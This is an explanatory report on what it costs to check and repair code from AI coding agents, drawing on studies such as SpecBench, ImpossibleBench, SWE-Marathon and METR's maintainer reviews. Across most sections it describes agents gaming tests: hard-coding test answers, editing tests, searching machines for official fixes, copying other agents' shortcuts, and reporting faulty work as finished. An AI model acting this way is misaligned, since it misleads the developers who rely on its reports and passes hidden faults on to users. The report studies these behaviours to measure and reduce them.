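# The Cost of Checking and Repairing Code Written by AI Agents That Take Shortcuts

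## How agent-written code reaches users and where its costs fall

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and revises its own work with little supervision. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, and it returns a set of edits minutes or hours later. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a tracker of public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, sampled 1,990 proposed changes, the latest from the end of November 2026, and found an agent's mark on 17.8% of them. The true share is probably higher, since some agents leave no mark and save their work under the developer's name.

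Someone still has to confirm that the code works. An agent's edits sometimes pass every check without doing what the developer asked, or work now but make the next change harder. The cost of such a fault depends a good deal on whether a reviewer finds it or a user or later developer runs into it.

### From request to running software

The owner of an online shop might want the delivery charge to depend on the weight of the parcel. A developer sends an agent the request, perhaps three sentences and a price list. The agent finds the relevant files, writes a function and runs the project's automated tests, which are small programs that feed the code a known input and compare the result with the right answer. If a test fails, the agent edits the code and tries again.

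Once the tests pass, the agent or the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to change the codebase that others can read and comment on before it takes effect. A server usually repeats the tests on a clean copy of the project, a practice called continuous integration. Reviewers ask for revisions or approve the proposal. A maintainer, who is responsible for accepting changes and keeping the code working, then merges it into the main version, and customers get it in the next release. When the courier raises its prices a year later, a different developer or agent opens the same file to update the code.

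Agents do much of the early work on pull requests, but people nearly always authorise the merge. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructed 29,585 pull-request histories across five tools. With Cursor, Devin and GitHub's Copilot, an agent saved the first edits in at least 96% of cases, yet software authorised fewer than 0.1% of the merges. With OpenAI's tools and Claude Code, a person saved the first edits in at least 95.6% of cases. Some of that difference may come from how edits are recorded, because OpenAI's Codex does not label its edits as its own. Nearly all the histories date from the middle of 2025. Where a bot carried out a merge, the log does not record who decided on it.

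A person who merges a pull request has not necessarily read the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agent pull requests had a recorded review. Agents alone wrote 58% of those reviews, people and agents together 34%, and people alone 8%. A human therefore left a recorded review on roughly 30% of agent pull requests, though maintainers may also read a change without commenting.

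Estimates of how much agent code is merged without human review differ more. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at over half of merged agent pull requests in mid-2025, falling to about 14%, the usual rate for human work, by early 2026. Amplifying's tracker put it at 56% of 268 merged pull requests in August 2026. Part of the gap comes from how review is defined. The tracker counts only reviewers other than the author, and it is not obvious whether the developer who launched an agent is the author of its work or a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice determines whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code.

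When a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work, according to its *Review output from Copilot*. That seems the better rule for other agents too, because someone who wrote a muddled request is unlikely to notice the problem.

### Shortcuts, mistakes and poor style

Suppose the shop's tests check three parcels. One kilogram should cost £4, five should cost £9 and twelve should cost £15. An agent could satisfy all three like this:

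```
def delivery_charge(kg):
    if kg == 1:  return 4
    if kg == 5:  return 9
    if kg == 12: return 15
    return 0
```

Suppose an agent writes shipping code that passes every test but charges nothing for a seven-kilogram parcel. The agent has taken a shortcut, which means it has satisfied the visible check on a task (a test, a reviewer or an instruction) without doing the work the check stands for. Real shortcuts can be much larger. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build whole systems, and one produced a 2,900-line "compiler" (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) that was really a lookup table of the test inputs.

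In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent implements the full price list but reads "over 10 kg" as "10 kg or more", so it overcharges for parcels of exactly 10 kg. In a case of poor style, the charges are all correct, but the agent has copied the price list into four files, so next year's price rise will need four edits instead of one.

All three cost money. Poor style is the easiest to spot because it is visible in the code. Static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, flag much of it automatically. Many of their warnings concern code smells, which are patterns common in bad code. Bergmann (2026) stresses in *Code smells, explained* that a smell is a warning sign and not itself a bug. The longer-term cost is technical debt, meaning design or code choices that save effort now but make later changes more expensive.

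A shortcut is harder to see than a mistake because the agent fits it to the tests. If a mistake gives wrong answers for a fraction *f* of all inputs, and the project has *n* tests with randomly chosen inputs, the chance that every test misses the mistake is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a mistake that affects a fifth of inputs, ten tests bring that chance down to about 11%, and more tests lower it further. For the lookup table, the chance is 100% however many tests the agent sees, because it can add a line for each. But the function above is wrong for almost all other inputs, so one test with a parcel the agent has never seen would probably expose it. Researchers who measure shortcuts therefore keep some tests hidden from the agent.

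Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. The term comes from the training of AI systems, where a system learns whatever earns the reward, including ways of earning it without producing the intended result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models, treats reward hacking as a special case of a false positive, a wrong solution that passes the tests. Ordinary false positives occur because the tests check too little, whereas in reward hacking the agent exploits a loophole, for instance by altering the tests or finding the official fix online. Outside the clearest cases, the two are hard to distinguish. An agent that builds each feature to pass that feature's test but never makes the features work together may be gaming the tests or may just be weak at design, and the finished code often looks the same either way.

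### Loud and silent failures

The cost of a fault also depends on how it shows itself. If the agent's function had ended with an error instead of `return 0`, the first seven-kilogram order would have stopped the checkout. This loud failure would have annoyed a customer, but the error message would have pointed to the line, and somebody would probably have repaired it the same day. The version that returns zero fails silently. The program runs, the customer has no complaint, and the shop loses money on parcels until someone compares the courier's invoices with the takings.

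Agents can also fail without visible signs when they aren't taking shortcuts. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 repair tasks and scored the repairs with the projects' own tests. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5, by now an old model, produced a plausible but wrong repair in all five runs. The wrong repairs for a given task resembled one another far more than repairs for unrelated tasks did, so the most likely explanation is that the model repeated the same misreading without trying to game anything. Running the agent again and checking whether its repairs agreed would not have caught these errors.

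Security is especially prone to silent failure because a missing safeguard has no visible effect until an attacker exploits its absence. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorted 170 such cases into omitted protections, inadequate protections and newly introduced weaknesses. Omitted protections were the largest group. In 22 cases, the agent left out an entire safeguard that the task required but nothing in the existing code suggested.

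A latent defect is a fault in accepted code that nobody has noticed yet. It is also an escaped defect once it has passed review and testing and reached users or later developers. A latent defect can spread into later code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents chains of three tasks on the same codebase. In one chain, an agent's first change split its input into lines incorrectly. Hidden tests caught the fault, but the agent never learned of it. The same agent succeeded on the second task when it started from the human developers' code, but failed when it started from its own because it reused the faulty logic.

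Pan and colleagues distinguish two problems that a later developer can inherit. Code debt is working code that is awkward to build on, while an inherited failure is code that was already broken. Both create extra work for the later developer, but tidier code fixes only code debt.

### Four costs and who pays them

The full cost of a change, *C*, is the sum of four terms:

*C* = *G* + *V* + *R* + *E*

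| Term | What it covers | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| *G*, generating | Model fees, computing time, the developer's time on the request | The developer or firm that uses the agent |
| *V*, verifying | Test servers, security scans, review by machines and people | Reviewers and maintainers, in paid or unpaid time |
| *R*, reworking | Repair of faults that the checks caught | The developer who asked for the change, sometimes the maintainer |
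| *E*, escaping | Expected loss from faults that nobody caught, including dearer changes later | Users, the firm that runs the software, later developers |

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) splits the same costs into nine items, from model fees to incidents, and does not assume that every organisation can assign each item neatly to one pull request. It also defines a "verification tax", which is (*V* + *R*) / *G* in this report's notation. A low value is not always good, because a team that approves everything unread has a very low verification tax and a large *E*. The paper's list has no separate item for later maintenance, which *E* includes here because somebody still bears the cost when a working change is expensive to alter.

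The terms depend on one another. Let *d* be the chance that a change arrives with a serious fault, *s* the chance that checking finds it, *r* the cost of repair before the merge, and *L* the loss if the fault escapes. On average, *R* = *d* × *s* × *r* and *E* = *d* × (1 − *s*) × *L*. Extra checking that raises *s* by a small amount Δ*s* saves *d* × Δ*s* × (*L* − *r*), and it is worth buying if it costs less than that. Shortcuts reduce the return on checking by lowering *s*. The team still pays for its tests, but they find nothing wrong with a change built to fit them. The calculation also assumes that whoever pays for the checking would otherwise bear the loss, which is often untrue.

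The automated part of *V* is cheap. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong repairs, and 270 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $23.30 in model fees, about nine cents each. Verification is expensive because it takes people's time. Bhati cites a Google figure that an author actively spends about 60 minutes getting an average change from review to acceptance, not counting the reviewer's time.

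Agents can also move work from the author to the reviewer. *Balancing AI tensions* (Baolin and Harvey) drew on 1,110 comments that Google engineers wrote in 2025 and found that time saved in writing code often went into auditing it. The reviewer did much of that auditing when an author generated a large change quickly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents objected to pull requests that lacked a reason for the change, evidence beyond passing tests, or a person who would answer for the code afterwards, because the reviewer then had to supply what was missing. They did not object to agent code as such. Both papers rely on opinions and self-reports, so they show where people notice extra work but not how much of it there is.

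Within one company, the same organization bears all four costs, even if one developer saves an afternoon and an alarm later wakes a different engineer. In an open-source project, where volunteers maintain code that anyone may use, a stranger can bear *G* and leave *V* to maintainers who never asked for the change.

### Why field data rarely isolate shortcuts

Most evidence from real projects covers defects of every kind, not just shortcuts. Researchers can see that a team reversed a change, that a later edit fixed a bug, or that a static analysis tool raised a warning, but usually not whether the original fault was a shortcut. If a developer later records "fix delivery charge for 10 kg parcels", the fault could have been the lookup table or the misread price list. Telling them apart requires a record of how the agent worked or a test the agent never saw.

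The largest counts of problems in AI-written code give almost no indication of how often an agent gamed a check. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) relays a study of 304,362 AI-written commits (saved sets of edits) that found 484,606 problems, but 89.1% of them were code smells, meaning poor style.

Results also depend on the measure used. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that AI-written code needed more automated test cycles than human code before it settled, but teams then reversed it less often. Counting reversals alone would make the agents look like an improvement, although the computing costs of AI-written code also grew somewhat faster. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found no uniform extra maintenance burden after the merge, but bug fixes made up a higher share of the maintenance that agent code received.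 Studies disagree on whether agent-written lines last longer than human-written ones before someone changes them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) traces these conclusions to choices like how long to follow the code and whether to count tool-generated files.

How long a line of code survives is an imperfect measure of its quality. A line may last because it is correct, or because nobody has yet entered an input that exposes its fault. Field data therefore miss shortcuts that nobody has noticed, and don't distinguish repaired shortcuts from other kinds of fault. Review times, security findings and outage reports have the same limits.

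## How often coding agents take shortcuts: SpecBench and related tests

In a laboratory, unlike in the field, researchers control what the agent sees. They can hide some tests from it, or set a task that no agent could finish honestly, and count how often it takes a shortcut. Reported rates range from zero to over 90%, depending on the model, the task and what counts as a shortcut.

### Features that work alone but not together

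SpecBench, the benchmark in which an agent wrote a lookup table instead of a compiler, measures shortcut-taking on large programs. Zhao and colleagues set 30 tasks in C, Python and Go. The smallest is a parser for JSON, a common data format, with a reference version of about 1,500 lines. The largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests that it can run as it works. About 93 more tests stay hidden until it has finished.

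The visible tests check one feature at a time. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The hidden tests combine features, as real queries do: join the tables, group by a column from one of them, then filter the groups. These tests add no new requirements, because the specification already says that the features must work together, and the reference program passes both sets. The "reward hacking gap" is then a subtraction:

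Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

An agent that built the whole system properly should have a gap of about zero between its visible and hidden test scores. Over roughly 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, running the now superseded Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies that Zhao and colleagues tried. Weaker models did almost as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones.

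Longer programs tended to have larger gaps. The worst-case gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 above 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code. At that rate, it would be roughly 50 points larger for the kernel than for the JSON parser. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so length is a poor predictor of the gap on any single task.

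Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. The usual fault was that the agent had built features in isolation. In one database, it had written separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and each piece passed its own test. But the pieces shared no record of which columns existed, so the grouping code could not find a column that the join had introduced. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A reviewer who opened the lookup table would see the problem at once, but isolated features look like competent code until the reviewer works out how they interact.

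The gap, Δ, therefore reflects both gaming and inability. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding visible tests that combined features. If agents had only lacked a reason to connect the features, the gap should have closed. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, although that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine points. It rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly moved on several other tasks. Weak design probably explains much of the gap. It is therefore safer to treat Δ as a measure of how much passing the visible tests overstates the quality of the finished program than as a rate of cheating.

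More attempts did not reliably help either. The run that produced the lookup table had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts replaced it with the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A manager who picked the version with the best visible test results would have made the same choice.

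Human supervision narrowed the gap but did not close it. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision, using a different set of tests. Its gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for unsupervised agents on the same task. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs. The tests that guided its development contained only valid programs, so nothing prompted the agent or its supervisor to check for this problem.

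### Catching deliberate shortcuts

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) isolated gaming more cleanly by altering tests to contradict the written instructions and telling agents to put the instructions first. An agent that follows the instructions must fail these tests, so any agent that passes has taken a shortcut. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, passed the tests on 76% of one set of impossible repairs to real projects, but on only 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised particular test inputs.

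Those models are now outdated, but the experiment also showed how much the rate of shortcuts depends on the set-up. On another set of puzzles, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when stricter instructions told it to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. Hiding the tests also brought successful shortcuts close to zero, but agents then did worse on ordinary tasks because they had less information to work from.

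In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 much longer tasks, which they estimated would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of agent and model five times on each task and examined the records of all 1,300 runs with the help of an AI judge. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one suspicious step, such as probing the checks or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, the finished work contained a clear bypass, so about three-quarters of the runs with a suspicious step ended in a submitted bypass. The share of runs with a submitted bypass was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

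None of the 132 bypasses earned any credit. That is encouraging, but Desai and colleagues had sent an AI agent to attack each task's checks in advance and repaired the weaknesses it found. A team adding a feature to its shop would rarely do that. The 10.2% is also a lower bound, because the audit could not detect an agent that fitted its code to the visible tests. SpecBench counts that behaviour, but it also counts bad design, so it overstates how often agents take shortcuts.

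A common shortcut is to look for the answer instead of working it out. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui had removed the official fixes and cut off the network, so there was nothing to find. Nearly every model searched anyway, first in the project's history and then elsewhere on the machine, typically after trying to solve the task legitimately and getting stuck. At least one model searched on every task except two of the easier ones. Gui flagged Claude Opus 4.8's actions on only one task and judged them to be ordinary engineering. Gui did not test any GPT models.

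Some of this searching would be sensible at work. An engineer with a Linux bug should check whether somebody has already fixed it, and reusing a correct fix is fine. Searches outside the project are more worrying because, as Gui points out, they could reach other projects and login credentials on a developer's own computer.

### Shortcuts that spread between agents

Firms can also run many agents on the same code, where each agent reads what the others have written. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether shortcuts spread this way. The agents, most of which ran GPT-5.6 Luna, worked on ImpossibleBench puzzles. Each puzzle had one faulty test, and the instructions forbade gaming it.

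Of agents working alone, 7% took a shortcut. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% took one when the record showed a teammate's shortcut marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Some of the effect occurred without a teammate. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 took a shortcut, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this.

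Rejecting shortcuts only partly deterred other agents from taking them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 shortcuts, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw that code in the record took a shortcut themselves. Warnings were more effective, but they had to come early, because 82% of agents ignored them once the shortcut was marked as accepted in the record. When an unlabelled record showed one agent taking a shortcut, 61 of 80 agents did the same. A warning from one honest agent cut that number to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2.

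Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one neighbour that took a shortcut, 44% also took one, compared with 2% of the rest. A team that merges one shortcut may therefore have to find and remove several.

The habit did not always last. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks took a shortcut. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the shortcut rate was 39% if the predecessor had seen an accepted shortcut and 32% if it had not. Vaid planted the first shortcut in most experiments, so the results are much better evidence of how the behaviour spreads than of how often it starts.

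Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted shortcut. But model rankings don't carry over reliably from one experiment to another. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5, the reverse of their order in SWE-Marathon.

### Fewer faults, each harder to find

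An agent's great advantage over a chatbot is that it can run its code, see the error and try again. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, measured what this buys. They gave six models 40 tasks in statistical programming. A chatbot simply wrote the script, while an agent could run it, revise it and decide when to stop. Success rose from 84% to 97%, and an agent's runs cost 3.4 times as much. Simply letting the chatbot revise its script achieved most of the gain. (In an earlier version with only two models, Galiani and colleagues reported a rise from 79% to 97% at 3.1 to 5.0 times the cost.)

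The agent removed almost all the loud failures, such as crashes, but only about half of the silent ones, such as plausible wrong numbers, which give the agent no sign that something is wrong.

The totals allow a rough estimate of how many failures were loud and how many were silent. Suppose the agent removed every loud failure and exactly half of the silent ones. Its 3 remaining failures per hundred scripts would then all be silent, so the chatbot's 16 would have been about 10 loud and 6 silent. Suppose also that a careful check takes 20 minutes and always finds the fault.

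| Per 100 scripts | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fail loudly | 10 | 0 |
| Run but give a wrong answer | 6 | 3 |
| Run, and so need checking | 90 | 100 |
| Checks needed per silent fault found | 15 | 33 |
| Hours of checking per silent fault found | 5 | 11 |

The agent's user is better off, with 97 correct scripts instead of 84. But total checking time has risen slightly, from 30 hours to 33, and the checks find half as many faults. In general, if a check takes time *c*, a share *q* of the scripts that look fine are wrong, and a check finds a fault with probability *s*, then each fault found takes *c* / (*q* × *s*) on average. Better agents lower *q*, and may also lower *s* if the remaining faults are subtle.

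This affects whether to check at all. A check is worthwhile only if *c* is less than *q* × *s* × (*L* − *r*), where *L* is the loss and *r* the repair cost, as before. When *q* falls from 6 in 90 to 3 in 100, *L* − *r* must be more than twice as large to justify a check. Someone writing a quick script for a chart may reasonably stop checking. For a published estimate or a payroll system, checking still makes sense because the loss is large, even though most checks will find nothing. Galiani and colleagues likewise advise researchers to keep checking code that seems to work.

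### Whether agents will report a faulty test

Finding silent faults would take much less work if agents reported the problems they noticed. Zhong and colleagues found an early hint that they might. When agents could flag an impossible task for a human and stop, GPT-5's shortcut rate on one set of repairs fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

In August 2026, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested the idea on eight newer models. The agents worked on nine programming problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contained bad data. These errors were already in the benchmark the problems came from. Agents got a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority, a written policy against gaming tests, both, or neither, with 360 runs for each arrangement.

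With neither the reporting tool nor the policy, agents took shortcuts in 23.6% of runs. The reporting tool alone lowered the rate to 15.0%, the policy alone to 9.7%, and the two together to 5.3%. Using both did not measurably reduce the number of problems the agents solved or raise the cost of the runs. Adding a single sentence to the instructions, which is what most developers would try first, lowered the rate only to 16.9%.

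Agents disclosed more when they had the reporting tool, but they still often left concerns unreported. Across the whole study, they voiced some concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, but mentioned one in the submitted answer in only 11.8%. They used the reporting tool in 16.4% of runs when they had it alone and in 26.4% when they also had the policy. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual defect. Such a report alerts a maintainer to a problem they could otherwise miss and tells them where it is. However, even when Gomez combined the reports with monitoring of the agents' reasoning, they identified the defect in only 48.3% of the runs where the tool was available.

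Gomez ran the full experiment only on models that took shortcuts in at least 8% of baseline runs, which excluded six models, so the 23.6% rate is too high for models in general. In 70 of the roughly 190 runs counted as shortcuts, the agent edited a test file but also submitted a correct solution, which many developers would forgive. Agents also read in the tool's description that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so some of the tool's effect may come from that instruction. Both Gemini models kept taking shortcuts under every arrangement, while the other six models in the full experiment stopped entirely when they had both the tool and the policy.

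### Do these rates carry over to ordinary work?

Most of these experiments were designed to elicit shortcuts, unlike most ordinary work. When Gomez ran the same models on nine problems with sound tests, shortcuts almost disappeared. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) comes closer to daily work, with 89 realistic command-line tasks, but it too relies on planted loopholes, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. It would therefore be a mistake to apply SWE-Marathon's 13.8% to a firm's pull requests.

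Real projects contain wrong tests and hard problems, so the rate in ordinary work is unlikely to be zero. Agents can also deliver wrong work that looks finished even without a trap. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the development histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation and built on the code left from earlier requests. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent never saw the results.

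The ten models include some of the newest in any of these tests. On average, they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains of requests ended with everything working.

| Model | Requests completed within chains | Chains working at the end | Chains with no fault at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
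| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

Ordinary mistakes could explain these figures without any gaming. If an agent completes each request correctly with probability 0.95 and failures are independent, it will complete 20 requests without a fault about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The average across the ten models was 39%. The actual failures were not independent, since requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. The agents had usually run and passed their own tests before declaring a request done.

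Cuadron and Gupta's rate covers every kind of wrong work, not only shortcuts. Some of the misses may not be the agent's fault, because an AI model wrote the requests from the hidden tests and could have left something out, although three families of models audited the wording. A real developer would also notice some of the failures between one request and the next. Still, the objection weakens the rates of deliberate gaming much more than the wider finding that agents hand over faulty work as finished. An operator who tracks only how often agents finish cannot tell faulty work from correct work. Mehta found that ranking models by how often they submit a repair gives a different order from ranking them by how often the repair is right.

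In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, models that judged whether a finished piece of code was correct were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A reliable outside check did help. When agents were told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work, the share of chains that ended in working order rose from 51% to 59%. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a test broke along the way by 3 to 9 percentage points.

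## Patches that pass tests but fail maintainers: METR's 2026 review study

Cuadron and Gupta's hidden tests caught faults that the agents' own tests had missed. But a hidden test checks only the behaviour its author thought of, while a maintainer also considers whether the code fits the project and will be easy to change. To test how far the two standards differ, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers to review agent-written patches (the sets of edits in a pull request) that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments.

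### How METR ran the reviews

The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems that human developers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the project as it stood before the fix, reads the problem report and writes its own repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent never sees the tests that grade it. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code. Others check that the repair has not broken anything else.

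METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 of the 500 problems, and most of the patches had passed the tests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who wrote each one. The blinding was imperfect, since agents have recognisable habits and a maintainer might remember a patch from the project's history. Maintainers sometimes reviewed several models' patches for the same problem, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

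The maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR assumed maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on a small sample of failing patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

### A third of the human patches failed too

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. On average, maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected ones probably needed only small changes.

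A raw acceptance rate would therefore exaggerate the agents' shortcomings. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's rate by the human rate. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. The test scores need no correction because every human patch passed the tests.

After this adjustment, the models' test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their maintainer scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps are enough to calculate the average scores. Let *T* be the share of problems on which an agent's patch passed the tests and *M* the share on which maintainers accepted it. Then *T* − *M* = 34.9 and *T* − *M* / 0.68 = 24.2, so *M* is about 23% and *T* is about 58%.

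| | Agent patches | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 68% |
| Accepted, as a share of those that passed | 39% | 68% |

The adjustment rests on only 47 patches, and METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty from that small sample. The true human acceptance rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. The maintainers were clearly stricter than the tests, but across that range the gap would vary from about 16 to 30 points.

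The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its large gap might reflect the project's standards or one strict person. Even when METR counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so fussiness about details does not explain the whole gap.

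METR also converted the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover only a narrow range of lengths.

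### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some did not solve the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Patches in the last group mostly need revision by their author, or add to technical debt if the maintainer merges them. The first two kinds have faults that the tests missed and that would have reached users without a careful reviewer.

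The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the share of acceptable patches, though many patches that would once have failed the tests now worked and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

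Few of these faults are likely to be shortcuts like lookup tables, because an agent cannot fit its code to tests it has never seen. Most probably come from ordinary misreadings and weak design.

METR's study gives only weak evidence that models are learning to pass tests faster than they are learning to write acceptable code. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainer scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be chance. It also depends heavily on GPT-5. When METR kept only models that had led the field at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, maintainer scores rose faster.

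### What the study leaves out

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers. An agent could probably fix many of the style problems in a second round, or avoid them with better instructions. In a real project, some of the rejected patches would be reworked rather than abandoned.

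The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, because the old versions of the projects could not run it. They had no automatic style checks or test results to consult, though METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. Automatic checks would have caught some of the untidy code before a person saw it. But METR made other allowances for the agents, deleting stray debugging files from their patches and asking maintainers to overlook missing tests.

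The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about large changes, where SpecBench found bigger gaps between visible and hidden tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The runs also predate a February 2026 upgrade to the agent software, which improved scores significantly according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the agents. A repeat with current models would almost certainly produce more patches that maintainers would accept, but the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance might not shrink if those scores rose as well.

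### FrontierCode: grading by the maintainer's standard

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tested newer models against a similar standard with its FrontierCode benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The current version of the benchmark dates from October 2026.

METR asked maintainers to judge each finished patch, whereas *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the maintainer writes criteria in advance and software applies them. Some criteria are "blockers", faults for which the maintainer would refuse the change, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Any other patch earns weighted points for each criterion it meets, including lesser ones such as readability. The software runs hidden tests and checks that the agent has not edited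 unrelated files, while an AI model judges style. Any tests the agent wrote must fail on the original broken code, because a test that passes there has not detected the problem. The task's author and Devin, an AI coding agent, also each try to get a deliberately wrong solution past the criteria.

One task was to write a helper function that would print every warning message in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and printed the others directly. The output was identical, so an ordinary test would have passed. But if a developer later changed the helper to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go to the file and the rest would still go to the screen, a flaw the maintainer had made a blocker.

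Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added larger tasks and more blockers, many of them for "thoroughness". For example, if a user reports a bug in one function and a sibling function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 49.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Weaker models fell much further behind than on the previous version. Kimi K3, an open model, dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%.

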